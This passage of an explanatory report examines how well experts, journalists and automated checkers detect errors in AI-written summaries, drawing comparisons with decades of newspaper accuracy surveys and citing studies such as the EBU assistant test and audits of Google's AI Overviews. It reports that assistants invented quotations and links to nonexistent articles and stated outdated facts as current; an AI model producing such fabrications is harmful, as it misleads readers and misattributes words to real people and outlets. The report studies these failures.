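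| No counterpart | Outdated answer |
| No counterpart | Refusal, or an answer to some other question |

Newspaper sources could still report a wrong action or cause, but only under a catch-all category. In San Jose, "general factual errors" made up 21% of all the errors marked, more than any named category. The newspaper list was most detailed about fairly rare errors, such as wrong ages, and had no specific categories for the errors in the largest group.

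Misspellings are mostly a human error. The toolkit twice spells the French politician Jordan Bardella's name "Barella". For an expert checking a summary, correct spelling is therefore a weaker sign of care when an AI wrote it than when a person did. The FRANK annotators ignored minor grammatical errors.

Outdated AI answers are a problem because, unlike a dated newspaper article, they appear to describe the present. When a Canadian broadcaster asked Microsoft's Copilot in 2025 what NATO does, it answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Copilot had accurately repeated a 2023 article, but by 2025 NATO had 32 members, including Sweden, which joined in 2024.

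The newspaper surveys asked about printed stories, so they have no equivalent of invented links. Google's Gemini gave links to articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that had never existed. NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted the articles.

### Classifying the errors in one summary

Suppose that another passage of the engineer's inquiry report reads:

> Burrowing animals had weakened the bank and probably caused the breach. Two of the five panel members disagreed and blamed the height of the river. The county had postponed repairs in 2018. Floodwater entered 62 homes and 9 shops.

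The AI summary of the passage reads:

> Burrowing animals caused the breach. The county had cancelled repairs in 2018. Floodwater entered 9 homes and 62 shops in the valley's worst flood since 1953. "Nobody listened to us," one resident said.

The summary ends with a link to a technical appendix that doesn't exist. No resident said those words, but the flood was the worst since 1953.

| Problem | 14 news categories | FRANK | BBC/EBU toolkit |
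|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" has gone | Overemphasis | Circumstance error | Unfaithful to source |
| "Cancelled", not "postponed" | None | Predicate error | Unfaithful to source |
| Homes and shops swapped | Wrong number | Entity error | Unfaithful to source |
| "Worst since 1953" added | None, because it is true | Out-of-article error | Source doesn't support claim |
| Resident's remark | Misquotation | Out-of-article error | Invented quotation |
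| Panel's disagreement missing | Omission | None | Missing viewpoint |
| Dead link | None | None | Invented link |

A careful checker would report four errors with the news categories, five with FRANK and seven with the toolkit. The four news errors include one that FRANK leaves out, the missing disagreement. FRANK's five include the true statement about 1953, which a newspaper source would accept.

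Which errors the engineer should count depends on what she wants to predict. If she wants to estimate how many of the claims she can't check are false, she should count only false claims, so the statement about 1953 counts as correct. If she wants to know whether the summary is a safe substitute for the report, the same statement counts as an error, because the model may be adding other things that she can't recognize as true. In either case, the dead link and the missing disagreement belong in separate tallies, since neither is a claim that the summary got wrong.

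### What can the expert settle from memory?

Someone who was there can most easily check names, places, dates and job titles. The engineer can also say whether the county cancelled the repairs or only postponed them, if she knew about the decision at the time.

The missing "probably" is harder to catch. If the engineer believes that animals caused the breach, the sentence will look right to her, and she'll have no reason to wonder how sure the panel was. To catch the error, she needs the source text, as she does for additions and most quotations. She can't remember everything every resident said, but she can search the report for "nobody listened" in a few seconds, and she needs no expertise to test a link.

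Checking a summary against its source won't reveal an outdated claim, because the source contains the same old information. A specialist who follows the subject may notice the problem at once, but anyone else has to look for a newer source.

Some claims will remain unsettled, so a checklist should have a category for them. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) includes a "non-checkable" category, and *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* labels some sentences "ambiguous". How these claims are counted can change the result considerably. With 15 claims right, two wrong and three unclear, the claim error rate is 10% if the unclear claims count as right, 25% if they count as wrong, and 12% if they are left out.

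Omissions are the hardest errors to find, because they leave no claim to check. In an example from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024, or about 11%. It left out the source's explanation that only 29 of the events had enough data for a conclusion, so the researchers had found an effect in 25 of 29 cases, or 86%. Checking the 219 and the 25 against the source would confirm both numbers but miss the omission.

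People who know an event well can notice what is missing, which is why omission is the most common judgement error in the newspaper surveys. But an engineer would probably not notice a missing paragraph on insurance.

Omissions also have no natural total to be measured against, because a summary could have included any number of things. Chang's coders got around this by choosing in advance a few facts that every story should contain and counting how many were missing. The engineer could do the same by listing, before she opens the summary, five things that any fair account of the collapse must mention.

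## How often is the expert right that something is wrong?

A source survey counts an error whenever the source marks one, even if the source is mistaken. In San Jose in 1980, William Tillinghast checked sources' complaints with the reporters who had written the stories. Sources had returned 270 stories and marked 246 errors. Tillinghast left out headlines, which reporters don't usually write. For the rest of the text, 47 reporters responded to 200 complaints and disputed 78% of them.

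Tillinghast breaks the complaints down by the kind of error and by the reporter's background:

| Complaints | Number | Accepted by the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 84 | 46% |
| Judgement errors | 116 | 5% |
| Reporter aged 35 or under | 109 | 14% |
| Reporter aged 36 or over | 91 | 40% |
| Under 10 years in journalism | 89 | 16% |
| 10 years or more | 111 | 33% |
| Had worked for one or two papers | 59 | 47% |
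| Had worked for three or more | 141 | 16% |

Tillinghast concludes that much of what people call error is a difference of opinion, and the reporters thought so too. When asked about 44 of the disputed complaints, about 60% said the source was too involved in the events to see them clearly, and just under 40% said the source might have had a pet project to promote.

But reporters have an interest too, since each complaint was about their own work. The differences between reporters suggest that this affected their answers. Sources found about as many errors in stories by experienced reporters as in stories by beginners. If the complaints against both groups were equally sound, both should have accepted the same share. But older reporters accepted nearly three times as many as younger ones. Tillinghast infers that there were probably more errors than reporters would or could admit.

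Reporters who had worked for several newspapers conceded less than those who had stayed at one or two, so experience doesn't explain everything. With only 47 reporters, a few stubborn people could have shifted these percentages a lot.

Reporters seldom have a reason to admit a mistake they didn't make, so the 46% is better read as a rough minimum for the share of factual complaints that were right than as a best estimate. The 5% is harder to interpret because Tillinghast put misquotations in the judgement group, and a recording could have settled many of those.

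The replies also give a minimum for the newspapers' error rate. Reporters accepted about 44 of the 200 complaints. Even if each of those errors was in a different story, only 16% of the 270 stories had an error that reporters accepted, compared with the 47% in which sources found errors. The true rate could be anywhere between the two, or higher if sources and reporters both missed some errors.

A newspaper's refusal to print a correction is even weaker evidence that a complaint was wrong. The newspapers in Scott Maier's survey corrected almost none of the errors that sources reported to them, while the San Jose reporters accepted nearly half of the factual complaints when they answered a researcher's questionnaire.

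### When did reporters give in?

In his other paper on the survey, Tillinghast looks at complaints in which the source had explained both the error and the correction. He prints 18 disputes over facts. In 11 of them, the disputed information had come from the source or was about the source, and reporters conceded the error in 10. They conceded only two of the other seven, both misspelled names. He chose these examples, so the exact proportions mean little, but the contrast is large.

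Several of his examples show why a dispute can be hard to settle:

| What the paper printed | What the source said | The reporter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of $250,000 | It was $2.5 million | Agreed |
| A victory by 318 votes | It was 480 votes | Correct at the time |
| Bottle rockets are the major cause of fires in the area | They are the major cause of *illegal firework* fires | Agreed |
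| Gold hunters can find about $30 worth a day on average | $30 is the least they can find | The notes say "average" |
| A student paper is undecided about liquor and tobacco ads | The question was only about beer and wine ads | Beer and wine are liquor |

The source had supplied the $2.5 million figure and knew what it should be, so the reporter had little basis for disputing the error. The figure of 318 votes came from someone else, and the count had apparently changed between the reporting and the survey, so the source compared an old number with a new one. An expert can easily make the same mistake with an AI summary of last year's report by marking a figure as wrong because a later report revised it.

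In the bottle rocket case, the source was a fire captain, and the newspaper had dropped a qualification. Tillinghast gives five examples of this type, all from people speaking about their own profession, and reporters conceded three. He also gives five complaints about paraphrasing that didn't involve special training, from people such as shopkeepers and a city councilman, and reporters conceded none of them. A specialist who says that a summary has dropped a word like "probably" or "illegal" may therefore deserve more trust than the low acceptance rate for judgement errors suggests.

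The gold hunter may have misremembered, since the reporter had notes. The dispute over liquor is about what the word means, so notes can't settle it. Many Americans use "liquor" only for spirits, and by that usage the source was right, although the reporter never conceded.

An expert can be right that a sentence is false even when the reporter quoted him accurately, as one physician's complaint shows. A newspaper had quoted him as saying that a baby's head is much larger than the rest of its body, which is impossible. He had meant that it is larger in proportion. The reporter's notes contained the impossible version, and the physician admitted that the mistake might have been his own.

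Other complaints were about the impression a story made. A judge who had overturned a city's ban on fireworks agreed that every fact and quotation was correct but thought the story made him look indifferent to fires. A supporter of a school principal objected that the paper had described the principal's transfer as voluntary, when the school board had forced it on him. The principal read a later story with the same account and did not object.

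Tillinghast suggests from cases like these that error is "largely a state of mind". That seems too strong for the factual disputes, in which reporters nearly always conceded when people corrected information about themselves. It fits the complaints about tone much better.

### Other tests of the checkers

Friendship may explain why William Blankenburg's sources were less critical of reporters they knew. But a reporter who knows a source may also write a better story, because the reporter can more easily call and ask. Porlezza recounts that Gary Lawrence and David Grey interviewed sources and reporters from Blankenburg's sample, and that some sources blamed errors on a lack of personal contact. Blankenburg's survey can't separate the two explanations because sources always knew whose work they were judging.

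An expert reading an ordinary AI summary knows that an AI wrote it, and may be harsher or more forgiving as a result. A study of AI text can avoid this problem by hiding who wrote each text. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists checked claims about weather reports without knowing which reports an AI had written.

Maier found in 2003 that sources and reporters often disagreed even about mathematical errors, especially when the data left room for interpretation. ChatGPT's figures on extreme weather would cause similar disagreement, because the percentage depends on whether to include events with too little data.

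Douglas Kocher and Eugene Shaw proposed comparing newspaper stories with official records instead of relying on the sources' opinions. As Porlezza and colleagues describe this method, called record comparison, researchers choose a record in advance and agree to treat it as correct, so nobody can change the standard after seeing the story.

Where good records exist, the method can test more than names and dates. Soroka's *Measuring Media Accuracy in the Era of Big Data* introduces studies that match thousands of news items with databases. One, by Kasper Welbers and colleagues, compared the *Guardian*'s coverage from 2006 to 2018 with a database of terrorist attacks in 131 countries. The number of stories about a country roughly followed the number of attacks there, but attacks in North America, Europe and Australia each got far more coverage than attacks elsewhere. The comparison measures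 emphasis without asking a source whether it was fair.

It still doesn't establish how much coverage would be right. Soroka and Christopher Wlezien acknowledge this limit in their study, which compares television coverage of unemployment with the official rate. A newspaper may have good reasons to write more about an attack nearby.

Checking claims against a record suits AI summaries better than news stories, because the source text can serve as the record for every claim. This check shows whether a claim is faithful to the source, but not whether it is true. It can also be slow. The annotators for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* spent most of their time looking for the relevant passages, so the researchers gave them a tool that highlighted likely ones.

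### What does the checker miss?

When a checker misses an error, there is no complaint for anyone to dispute. Tillinghast's reporters could reject the sources' false alarms, but nobody asked them to point out errors the sources had missed.

The 2009 Irish study hints that sources overlook many errors. The researchers' own check found errors in more than half of the items, but only 3.4% of the sources called the errors they found serious. These figures measure different things, so the sources may have missed many errors, or they may have noticed them and not cared.

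Researchers can measure missed errors directly by planting some. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check long research reports written by AI. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the field as first author. Each proposed six research questions, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they received were hidden tests with known answers. In four out of five of these tests, the researchers had altered a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or attaching the wrong citation. The specialists knew that they had to pass hidden tests to receive full payment.

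The specialists, who were working in their own fields with money at stake, judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Their accuracy on the altered claims was between 51%, if they got every unaltered claim right, and 76%, if they got every unaltered claim wrong. They therefore misjudged roughly a quarter to a half of the planted errors.

The task was harder than the flood engineer's. Checking one claim in such a report can take hours of reading across the literature, whereas she only has to remember when a bank collapsed at a site where she worked. Still, an expert can approve a claim that is wrong.

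### How well do checkers of AI text agree?

When two experts disagree about whether a claim is right, at least one of them is wrong, though they can also agree and both be wrong. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge individual claims from AI answers about political news. They measured the specialists' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Alpha was 0.39 for whether claims were right and 0.83 for classifying the sources that an answer cited, for example as scholarly or journalistic.

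At an alpha of 0.39, how often a second expert would agree with a complaint depends on how many claims are wrong. The final NewsBench test was designed so that 20% of its claims were unsupported. If each expert marks 20% of the claims as false, this alpha means that two experts agree on about 80% of all claims, mostly because they accept the same true ones. If one expert marks a claim as false, the chance that the other does too is 0.20 + 0.39 × 0.80, or about 51%. That is close to the 46% of factual complaints that San Jose reporters accepted, although the reporters, unlike a second expert, had their own work to defend.

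Checkers may also report similar numbers of errors without finding the same ones. In *Real-World Summarization*, two groups of people marked errors in the same AI summaries. They marked 176 and 154 errors in the longer summaries, but only about a fifth of the errors matched on a strict comparison and about a third on a looser one. In the shorter summaries, about 11% matched on the strict comparison and about 28% on the looser one. Such a small overlap suggests that both groups missed errors, and statisticians can use it to estimate how many.

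The three meteorologists in *Zephyrus-R1* labelled the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral, and disagreed significantly. But when the researchers compared the experts' labels with those of language models, one label was "supported" and the other "refuted" in fewer than one comparison in ten. Most of the other disagreements were about whether there was enough evidence to decide.

These tests mostly concern false statements. Agreement on omissions is harder to measure because an omission leaves no claim to label. *Zephyrus-R1* partly avoids this problem by also taking claims from a reference weather report and checking whether the AI report supports them. If the reference mentions a cold front and the AI report doesn't, two experts can label the omission. The engineer's list of five things that any account of the collapse must mention would work the same way.

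Without such a list, experts must first agree on what matters. *PremiseCheck* (2026) reuses a collection of peer-review comments, some written by people and some by AI, that natural scientists had assessed. Many of the comments the scientists had marked as incorrect turned out to contain errors of judgement rather than fact, so an expert who calls something wrong is often disagreeing with a judgement. Two of the *PremiseCheck* researchers separately sorted 178 comments using the experts' written reasons. They agreed fairly well on which errors were factual, scoring 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha. Written reasons therefore make it much easier for someone else to tell whether an expert is disputing a fact or a judgement.

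### When a second look changes the verdict

First verdicts can change in either direction. Wilde and colleagues report that a senior review of more than 200 claims the fact-checkers had passed found 60% of them wrong or ambiguous. Some of these had passed under the rules, because the fact-checkers were told to mark a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and as true if it was ambiguous. The reviewed claims were also probably not typical, since supported claims far outnumbered unsupported ones in the full collection. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show that the fact-checkers missed most errors.

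*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes changes in the opposite direction. An automated audit of an AI research system called XCIENTIST left 26 records unverified after a limited search for evidence. A model with web access then searched more widely and found support for 22 of them. Of the other four, one claim had drifted from its evidence and three remained unresolved. People also reviewed 20 selected records from the wider study and kept 14 of the automated labels. An expert who can't find support for a claim should record that they found none, not that the claim is wrong. Counting all 26 unverified records as errors would have overstated the number of errors in XCIENTIST's work many times over.

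Experts judge claims more accurately when they have an argument to respond to. After their poor first results, the specialists in *DeepFact* received AI verdicts that disagreed with the existing labels, along with the evidence for each side, and decided which case was stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Much of this improvement may be due to the AI systems, which did the searching. But the specialists still had to recognize the better argument, and they were evidently much better at this than at checking a claim alone.

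### When is the expert's verdict strong evidence?

The more accurate a summary is, the less likely an expert's complaint about it is to be right. Suppose an expert catches 80% of wrong claims and mistakenly marks 2% of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong, she marks 160 real errors and 16 correct claims, so 91% of her complaints are right. If only 30 of the 1,000 are wrong, the same expert marks 24 real errors and about 19 correct claims, so only a little over half of her complaints are right. As AI summaries improve, experts will need to check their complaints more carefully to keep false alarms from outnumbering real errors.

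A complaint is most convincing when the expert can give the right answer and show its source. It helps if the claim concerns something she did or saw herself. Stray thinks sources have their own agendas but are good at catching basic errors in names, dates, places and figures, and the San Jose disputes support him. A complaint about emphasis needs more support, ideally from someone with a different interest in the story. If that person also objects before hearing the first expert's opinion, the complaint is probably about more than taste.

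By this standard, the flood engineer's complaint about the date is strong. She worked on the site, the date of a collapse is recorded, and she can name the right day. Her complaint about the quotation is weaker. She heard a farmer say there was no warning, but the chair of the inquiry could have said the same when she wasn't there. She needs the inquiry report to rule that out, and it confirms both of her complaints.

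## What have knowledgeable checkers found in AI summaries?

The closest AI counterpart to a source survey is a study by the BBC and the EBU, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, checked about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Unlike newspaper sources, the journalists had seldom taken part in the events described. But their newsrooms had covered the stories, and the assistants often cited that coverage, so a journalist could see at once when an answer misreported the broadcaster's own article.

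The organizers started with questions that people had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had published something about, regardless of difficulty. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put all 30 to the free version of each assistant, asking it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Some added questions about their own countries, but the main figures cover only the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

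The 271 journalists didn't know which assistant had written an answer. They rated each answer on its accuracy and on whether the cited sources supported it, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. On each criterion an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. By that standard, the flood engineer's wrong date would probably be a minor issue and the misattributed remark a significant one.

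Project teams then checked the evidence for every significant issue, which should have removed many false alarms like those the San Jose reporters complained about. The published method includes no similar check on answers that had passed, so errors the journalists missed probably went uncounted.

### What was wrong with the answers?

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The table gives the share of answers with a significant issue. The accuracy column excludes quotations, and the quotation column covers only the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation.

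| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Accuracy | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

If wrong quotations count as inaccuracies, 20% of all answers had a significant accuracy problem, and the four assistants had similar rates, from 18% to 22%.

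Gemini's 76% is twice the figure for any other assistant, but most of the gap comes from sourcing. Its answers often had no usable link or a link that didn't support the claim. On general accuracy, Gemini had the fewest significant problems. Someone who ranked the assistants by their links would have put Gemini last, and someone who ranked them by their facts would have put it first. The dead link in the engineer's summary is therefore weak evidence about the dates and figures next to it. (The EBU's totals compare assistants, though, not single answers. Gemini's answers with bad links may still have been less accurate than its answers with good ones.)

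Many of the inaccuracies were out-of-date facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer.

In other cases, the assistant had the right source but misreported it. ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed the remark to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, the answer contained three faulty quotations. Two appear to be invented, and the third reworded what the union's leader had said.

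The error rate also depended heavily on the question. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of those about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar and 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could easily have moved the 45% up or down by several points. Because the organizers had to choose the questions well in advance, they left out most breaking stories, which assistants are known to handle worse.

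### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had run a similar test alone, on answers from December 2024. The EBU compares that round with the BBC's part of the later study:

| Significant issue | BBC, first round (362 answers) | BBC, second round (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The 14-point fall in the top row has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real. The six-point fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance. It also came mainly from Gemini, whose rate fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

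The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second round look worse. But the second round had fewer breaking stories, which should have had the opposite effect.

The companies have since replaced the models behind these assistants. OpenAI had moved ChatGPT's free users from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 before the EBU published its results in October 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still using the 45% figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). That figure describes the free assistants of mid-2025 and probably overstates the error rate of current ones, but this study can't show by how much.

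A smaller test from August 2026 suggests that chatbots now do fairly well at one difficult task, rejecting false claims built into a question. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, wrote 30 questions around falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question, described in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The EBU's questions weren't meant to mislead, so the two tests measure different skills, and a chatbot that rejects a false premise can still get a date wrong.

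### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

Most of the large 2026 tests cover AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. There are too many of these summaries for people to check by hand, so researchers use a second language model to check them.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. The AI model Grok 4.1 Fast split each overview into single claims and rewrote each one to make sense alone. It then compared every claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited, and classified it by whether the pages supported it, contradicted it, disagreed with each other about it or didn't mention it.

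The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims. They didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. For example, one overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Someone who knows spaceflight might catch that error from memory, but most readers would have no reason to doubt the claim.

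Unsupported claims in AI summaries cluster, as errors in newspaper stories do. The overviews had about 13 claims each, and 41.9% of the overviews had no unsupported claims. If unsupported claims were independent, only about 22% of overviews of that length would have none. Another 205 overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims.

Oumi, a company that makes checking models, tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* and reported a much higher rate of unsupported claims. The test used SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model to check whether the cited sources supported each claim. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews had the right answer, but the sources supported only 67% of the claims. 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

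Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when an older Gemini model wrote the overviews. According to Search Engine Land, 85% of the answers in that round were correct. The Decoder reports that between that round and the later one, the share of correct answers that readers couldn't fully verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%. The overviews would therefore have seemed better to an expert checking from memory but worse to a careful non-expert who had only the links.

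A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and some of its official answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results on Google's own corrected version of the test. Google's point about typical searches is convincing, since few people look up such obscure facts. The 91% is best read as accuracy on hard questions, and it covers only the answer to the question, not the other facts in the overview.

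### Why do tests of the same product disagree?

Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims lacked support, and Oumi found that 33% did. Oumi used harder questions and compared each claim with only the passage that a link pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues used every cited page in full. A claim supported three paragraphs below the linked passage could fail Oumi's test but pass the one Xu and colleagues used.

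Results on health differ even more. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of the claims in overviews about health, the highest share for any subject. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used 3,611 health questions put to Google in September 2026, estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements. One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

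Differences in the questions explain some of the gap. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, from popular searches that were mostly a few words long. Agnoli and colleagues used questions that were written to resemble conversations with a medical chatbot and averaged 44 words. Long questions with many conditions are harder to answer from one web page.

Differences in the checkers explain more of the gap between the two studies' results. Agnoli and colleagues used a small model, an earlier one related to Oumi's, and compared its verdicts on 100 statements with those of human coders. They disagreed on 19, and in 16 of these the coders found support that the model had missed. The 56.7% is corrected for such mistakes, but only roughly, because the correction is based on just 100 statements. The two studies also treated uncited statements differently. Xu and colleagues compared every claim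 with all the pages cited anywhere in the overview. Agnoli and colleagues left uncited statements out of the 56.7% and reported separately that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

Overviews cited no sources for 6.4% of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as low risk and 17.6% of those they classed as high risk, such as possible emergencies. Readers were therefore more likely to have no sources to check when a mistake could do more harm.

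### What do automated checkers miss?

Xu and colleagues had two people review 100 of their checker's verdicts. The reviewers agreed with 98, and the other two verdicts were too generous to the overview. Splitting the overviews into claims was less reliable. In a sample of 100 overviews, the model overlooked 273 facts, about one in six, and nobody checked those. Some overviews rated fully supported may therefore have contained an unsupported fact that the model missed.

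The checker could also raise false alarms. It couldn't read social media posts or YouTube videos, which some overviews cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11% would fall to about 5%. It also rejected more than half of the claims about weather and climate, mostly because forecasts had changed after the overview was written but before the cited page was collected. The newspaper checker who compared an old vote count with a new one made the same mistake.

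These checkers also test only whether claims are faithful to the cited pages, so they miss errors copied from those pages and anything the summary leaves out. (Xu and colleagues' label "omitted" refers to claims missing from the cited pages, not to content missing from the summary.) A lenient checker may also accept small changes in meaning. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes one such change, the tendency of chatbots to turn "was effective in this study" into "is effective".

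Agnoli and colleagues measured omissions against lists that physicians had written in advance, one for each question, usually with about 12 items. An answer might earn seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and in a separate sample it agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

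The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. When a list named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made it. The completeness score is probably too harsh for search summaries, because the physicians had a full reply to a patient in mind and the overviews averaged 283 words. Still, the gap between the scores suggests that a checker who looks only at the claims on the page will miss the larger problem, which is what the overviews leave out.

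Agnoli and colleagues also found no relation between an overview's accuracy, judged by the physicians' lists, and the share of its statements that its sources supported. Both measurements were noisy, which can hide a real relation, so the safer conclusion is that any relation isn't strong. If there is none, readers would learn almost nothing about whether an overview's medical advice is sound by checking it against its links.

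### Authors checking summaries of their own papers

Researchers are about as well placed as anyone to check summaries of their own papers. In *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation*, ChatGPT summarized five University of Louisville papers in early 2023. It wrote four texts on each: a 500-word summary, a version for 13-year-olds, a statement of the most important finding and an account of the practical consequences. One author of each paper rated the texts without knowing that an AI had written them.

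Average ratings fell between 3 and 5, with 5 the highest. Authors consistently rated the 500-word summary lowest and preferred the simpler version and the statement of the main finding. Longer, more detailed texts give an author more to object to, so the low ratings may have little to do with how well ChatGPT understood the papers. Only five authors, all from one university, rated the summaries, and the model is now more than three years old. A rating of 4 also doesn't show how many claims were wrong.

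Individual authors sometimes find serious errors. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* describes how a researcher, Williams-Hoffman, discovered that her publisher, Elsevier, had put AI-written questions and answers about her study on its website. The text gave the impression that her conclusions rested on three measurements. She said she would "toss" any paper in her field that had analysed only three samples. Nobody had told her about the text, and getting it corrected took several weeks and many messages. Elsevier then deleted the whole section without telling her. Cases like this reach the public only when an author happens to check, so, like newspaper corrections, they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

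Authors can easily spot some errors that almost no one else would notice. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* lists mistakes in five models' summaries of a research paper. Gemini's summary gave the paper's fact-checking method as FactCheck, when it was FaStFact. Both are real fact-checking tools, so the sentence seems plausible to anyone who hasn't read the paper.

Authors have also judged AI reviews of their papers, which, like summaries, depend on reading the paper correctly. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every submission to its 2026 meeting an AI review and surveyed authors, reviewers and organizers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports from 5,834 responses that people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional and asked for opinions, so it doesn't establish whether the AI reviews contained fewer errors.

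### Specialists and clinicians

Other studies use specialists who know the field but didn't write the paper being summarized. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), experienced specialists wrote ten summaries of headache research, and three AI models wrote summaries for comparison. The experts' summaries scored slightly better, though not on every measure. Readers picked out the expert's summary from a set of four in 32 of 50 attempts, while guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. Some recognized the AI summaries by mistakes a specialist wouldn't make, such as describing the summary as a systematic review.

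In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, two raters scored the accuracy of 204 summaries for the public and of the ChatGPT-4 versions, and both gave full marks to more of the AI versions. One gave full marks to 71% of the original summaries and 82% of the AI ones. The other was stricter, giving full marks to 62% and 79%.

Experts sometimes agree even less. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* reports almost equal average scores for summaries by human researchers (7.97) and by OpenAI's GPT-5 Deep Research (8.06). But agreement between the expert raters was only 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the near-tie mostly reflects their different ideas of a good summary. Asking them to mark particular errors would probably have given a clearer result.

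Small samples are another weakness. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), three raters checked ten summaries of search results written by GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. They found five correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. The faults included added details, omitted results, and guesses about why a result was relevant. With only ten summaries, the true share of fully correct ones could be from about 20% to 80%.

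Clinicians who use AI to write up their own consultations are more like the newspaper sources, because they were present at the events being summarized. Axios reports a Yale study from May 2026 in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI drafts. The finished notes were generally as good as before, but the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted.

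In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians read summaries of simulated medical records, some written by AI and some by other clinicians. They thought inaccuracies were rare in both and rated the AI summaries better at including everything important. Their main complaint was that the AI summaries contained unnecessary information. About 92% agreed that the clinicians' summaries had none, but only 41% agreed for the AI ones.

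Summarizing a written record is probably easier than turning a conversation into a note, but the checkers also differ in how easily they can notice an omission. A student who asked a patient how long the pain had lasted will notice when the answer is missing from the note, while someone reading a summary of a stranger's record has to check it against the record.

### Why can't the percentages be ranked?

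The table lists the main results, with an American newspaper survey for comparison. Where a study reported the share that passed, the table gives the share that failed.

| Study | Checker | What counted as a problem | Share of what? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US newspapers, 2005 | People named in the stories | Any error they marked | 3,287 stories | 61% |
| EBU | Journalists | Any issue | 2,709 answers | 81% |
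| EBU | Journalists | A significant issue | 2,709 answers | 45% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI model | No support in cited pages | 98,020 claims | 11% |
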